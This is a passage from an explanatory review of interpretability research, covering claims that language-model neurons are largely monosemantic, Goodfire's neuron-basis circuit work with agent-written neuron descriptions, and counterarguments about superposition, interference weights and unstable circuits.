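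The team still prioritises root-cause analysis, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. A partial circuit may be enough for root-cause analysis, since an investigator can trace where the answer 491 came from without examining most of the network, which a complete account of the model would have to cover. The team has therefore retreated more from the most ambitious goal than from causal explanation.

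### Whether neurons are already readable

Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. They think the field gave up too early on neurons, the units that attribution graphs replace with learned features. The usual argument for replacing them is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts.

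*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this. One of the main examples was InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, using the same data and model size, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the model, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of mixing unrelated things.

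Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron's two poles are its strongly positive and strongly negative activations. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons whose function gradually extends to related cases. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" never appear side by side.

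If this is right, auditors could trace circuits through the model's own neurons and would not need to ask whether a substitute works the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also builds circuits directly from neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes", each for one kind of computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others.

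They also automated the labelling, which takes a lot of human effort in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues had found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Tigges and colleagues instead had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
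- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on its description, repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that such a simulation could repair.
- Agents used them to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive, because an agent can't write such text without some idea of what activates the neuron. The first is easier to achieve, since random text usually has nothing to do with a neuron's subject. Distinguishing a passage that activates the neuron from a closely related one that doesn't would be harder, and more useful for predicting a model's behaviour.

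Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen estimates preliminary. The estimates depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with several unrelated roles. Their account works best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. They justify this focus on the grounds that ablating the weaker activations raises average loss only slightly. But an average can hide a large effect on a few prompts, and an auditor may be looking for rare behaviour.

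The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Other researchers still consider neurons the wrong units. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They also raise a problem that would remain even if the units were perfectly readable. Because all components communicate through a residual stream of limited size, two that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights. Someone reading the weights might mistake this interference for part of a mechanism.

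Ameisen and colleagues had run into this problem with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games, and more of them made sense once the researchers accounted for which features are active together on real text. Goodfire's results partly avoid this problem because Tigges and colleagues study neurons in circuits that are active on actual inputs, but their explanations therefore depend on the inputs they use.

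Even if neurons were readable, the circuits they form might not be compact or stable. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found varied greatly from prompt to prompt, so an auditor might understand every neuron involved in one answer and still find mostly different neurons in the next.
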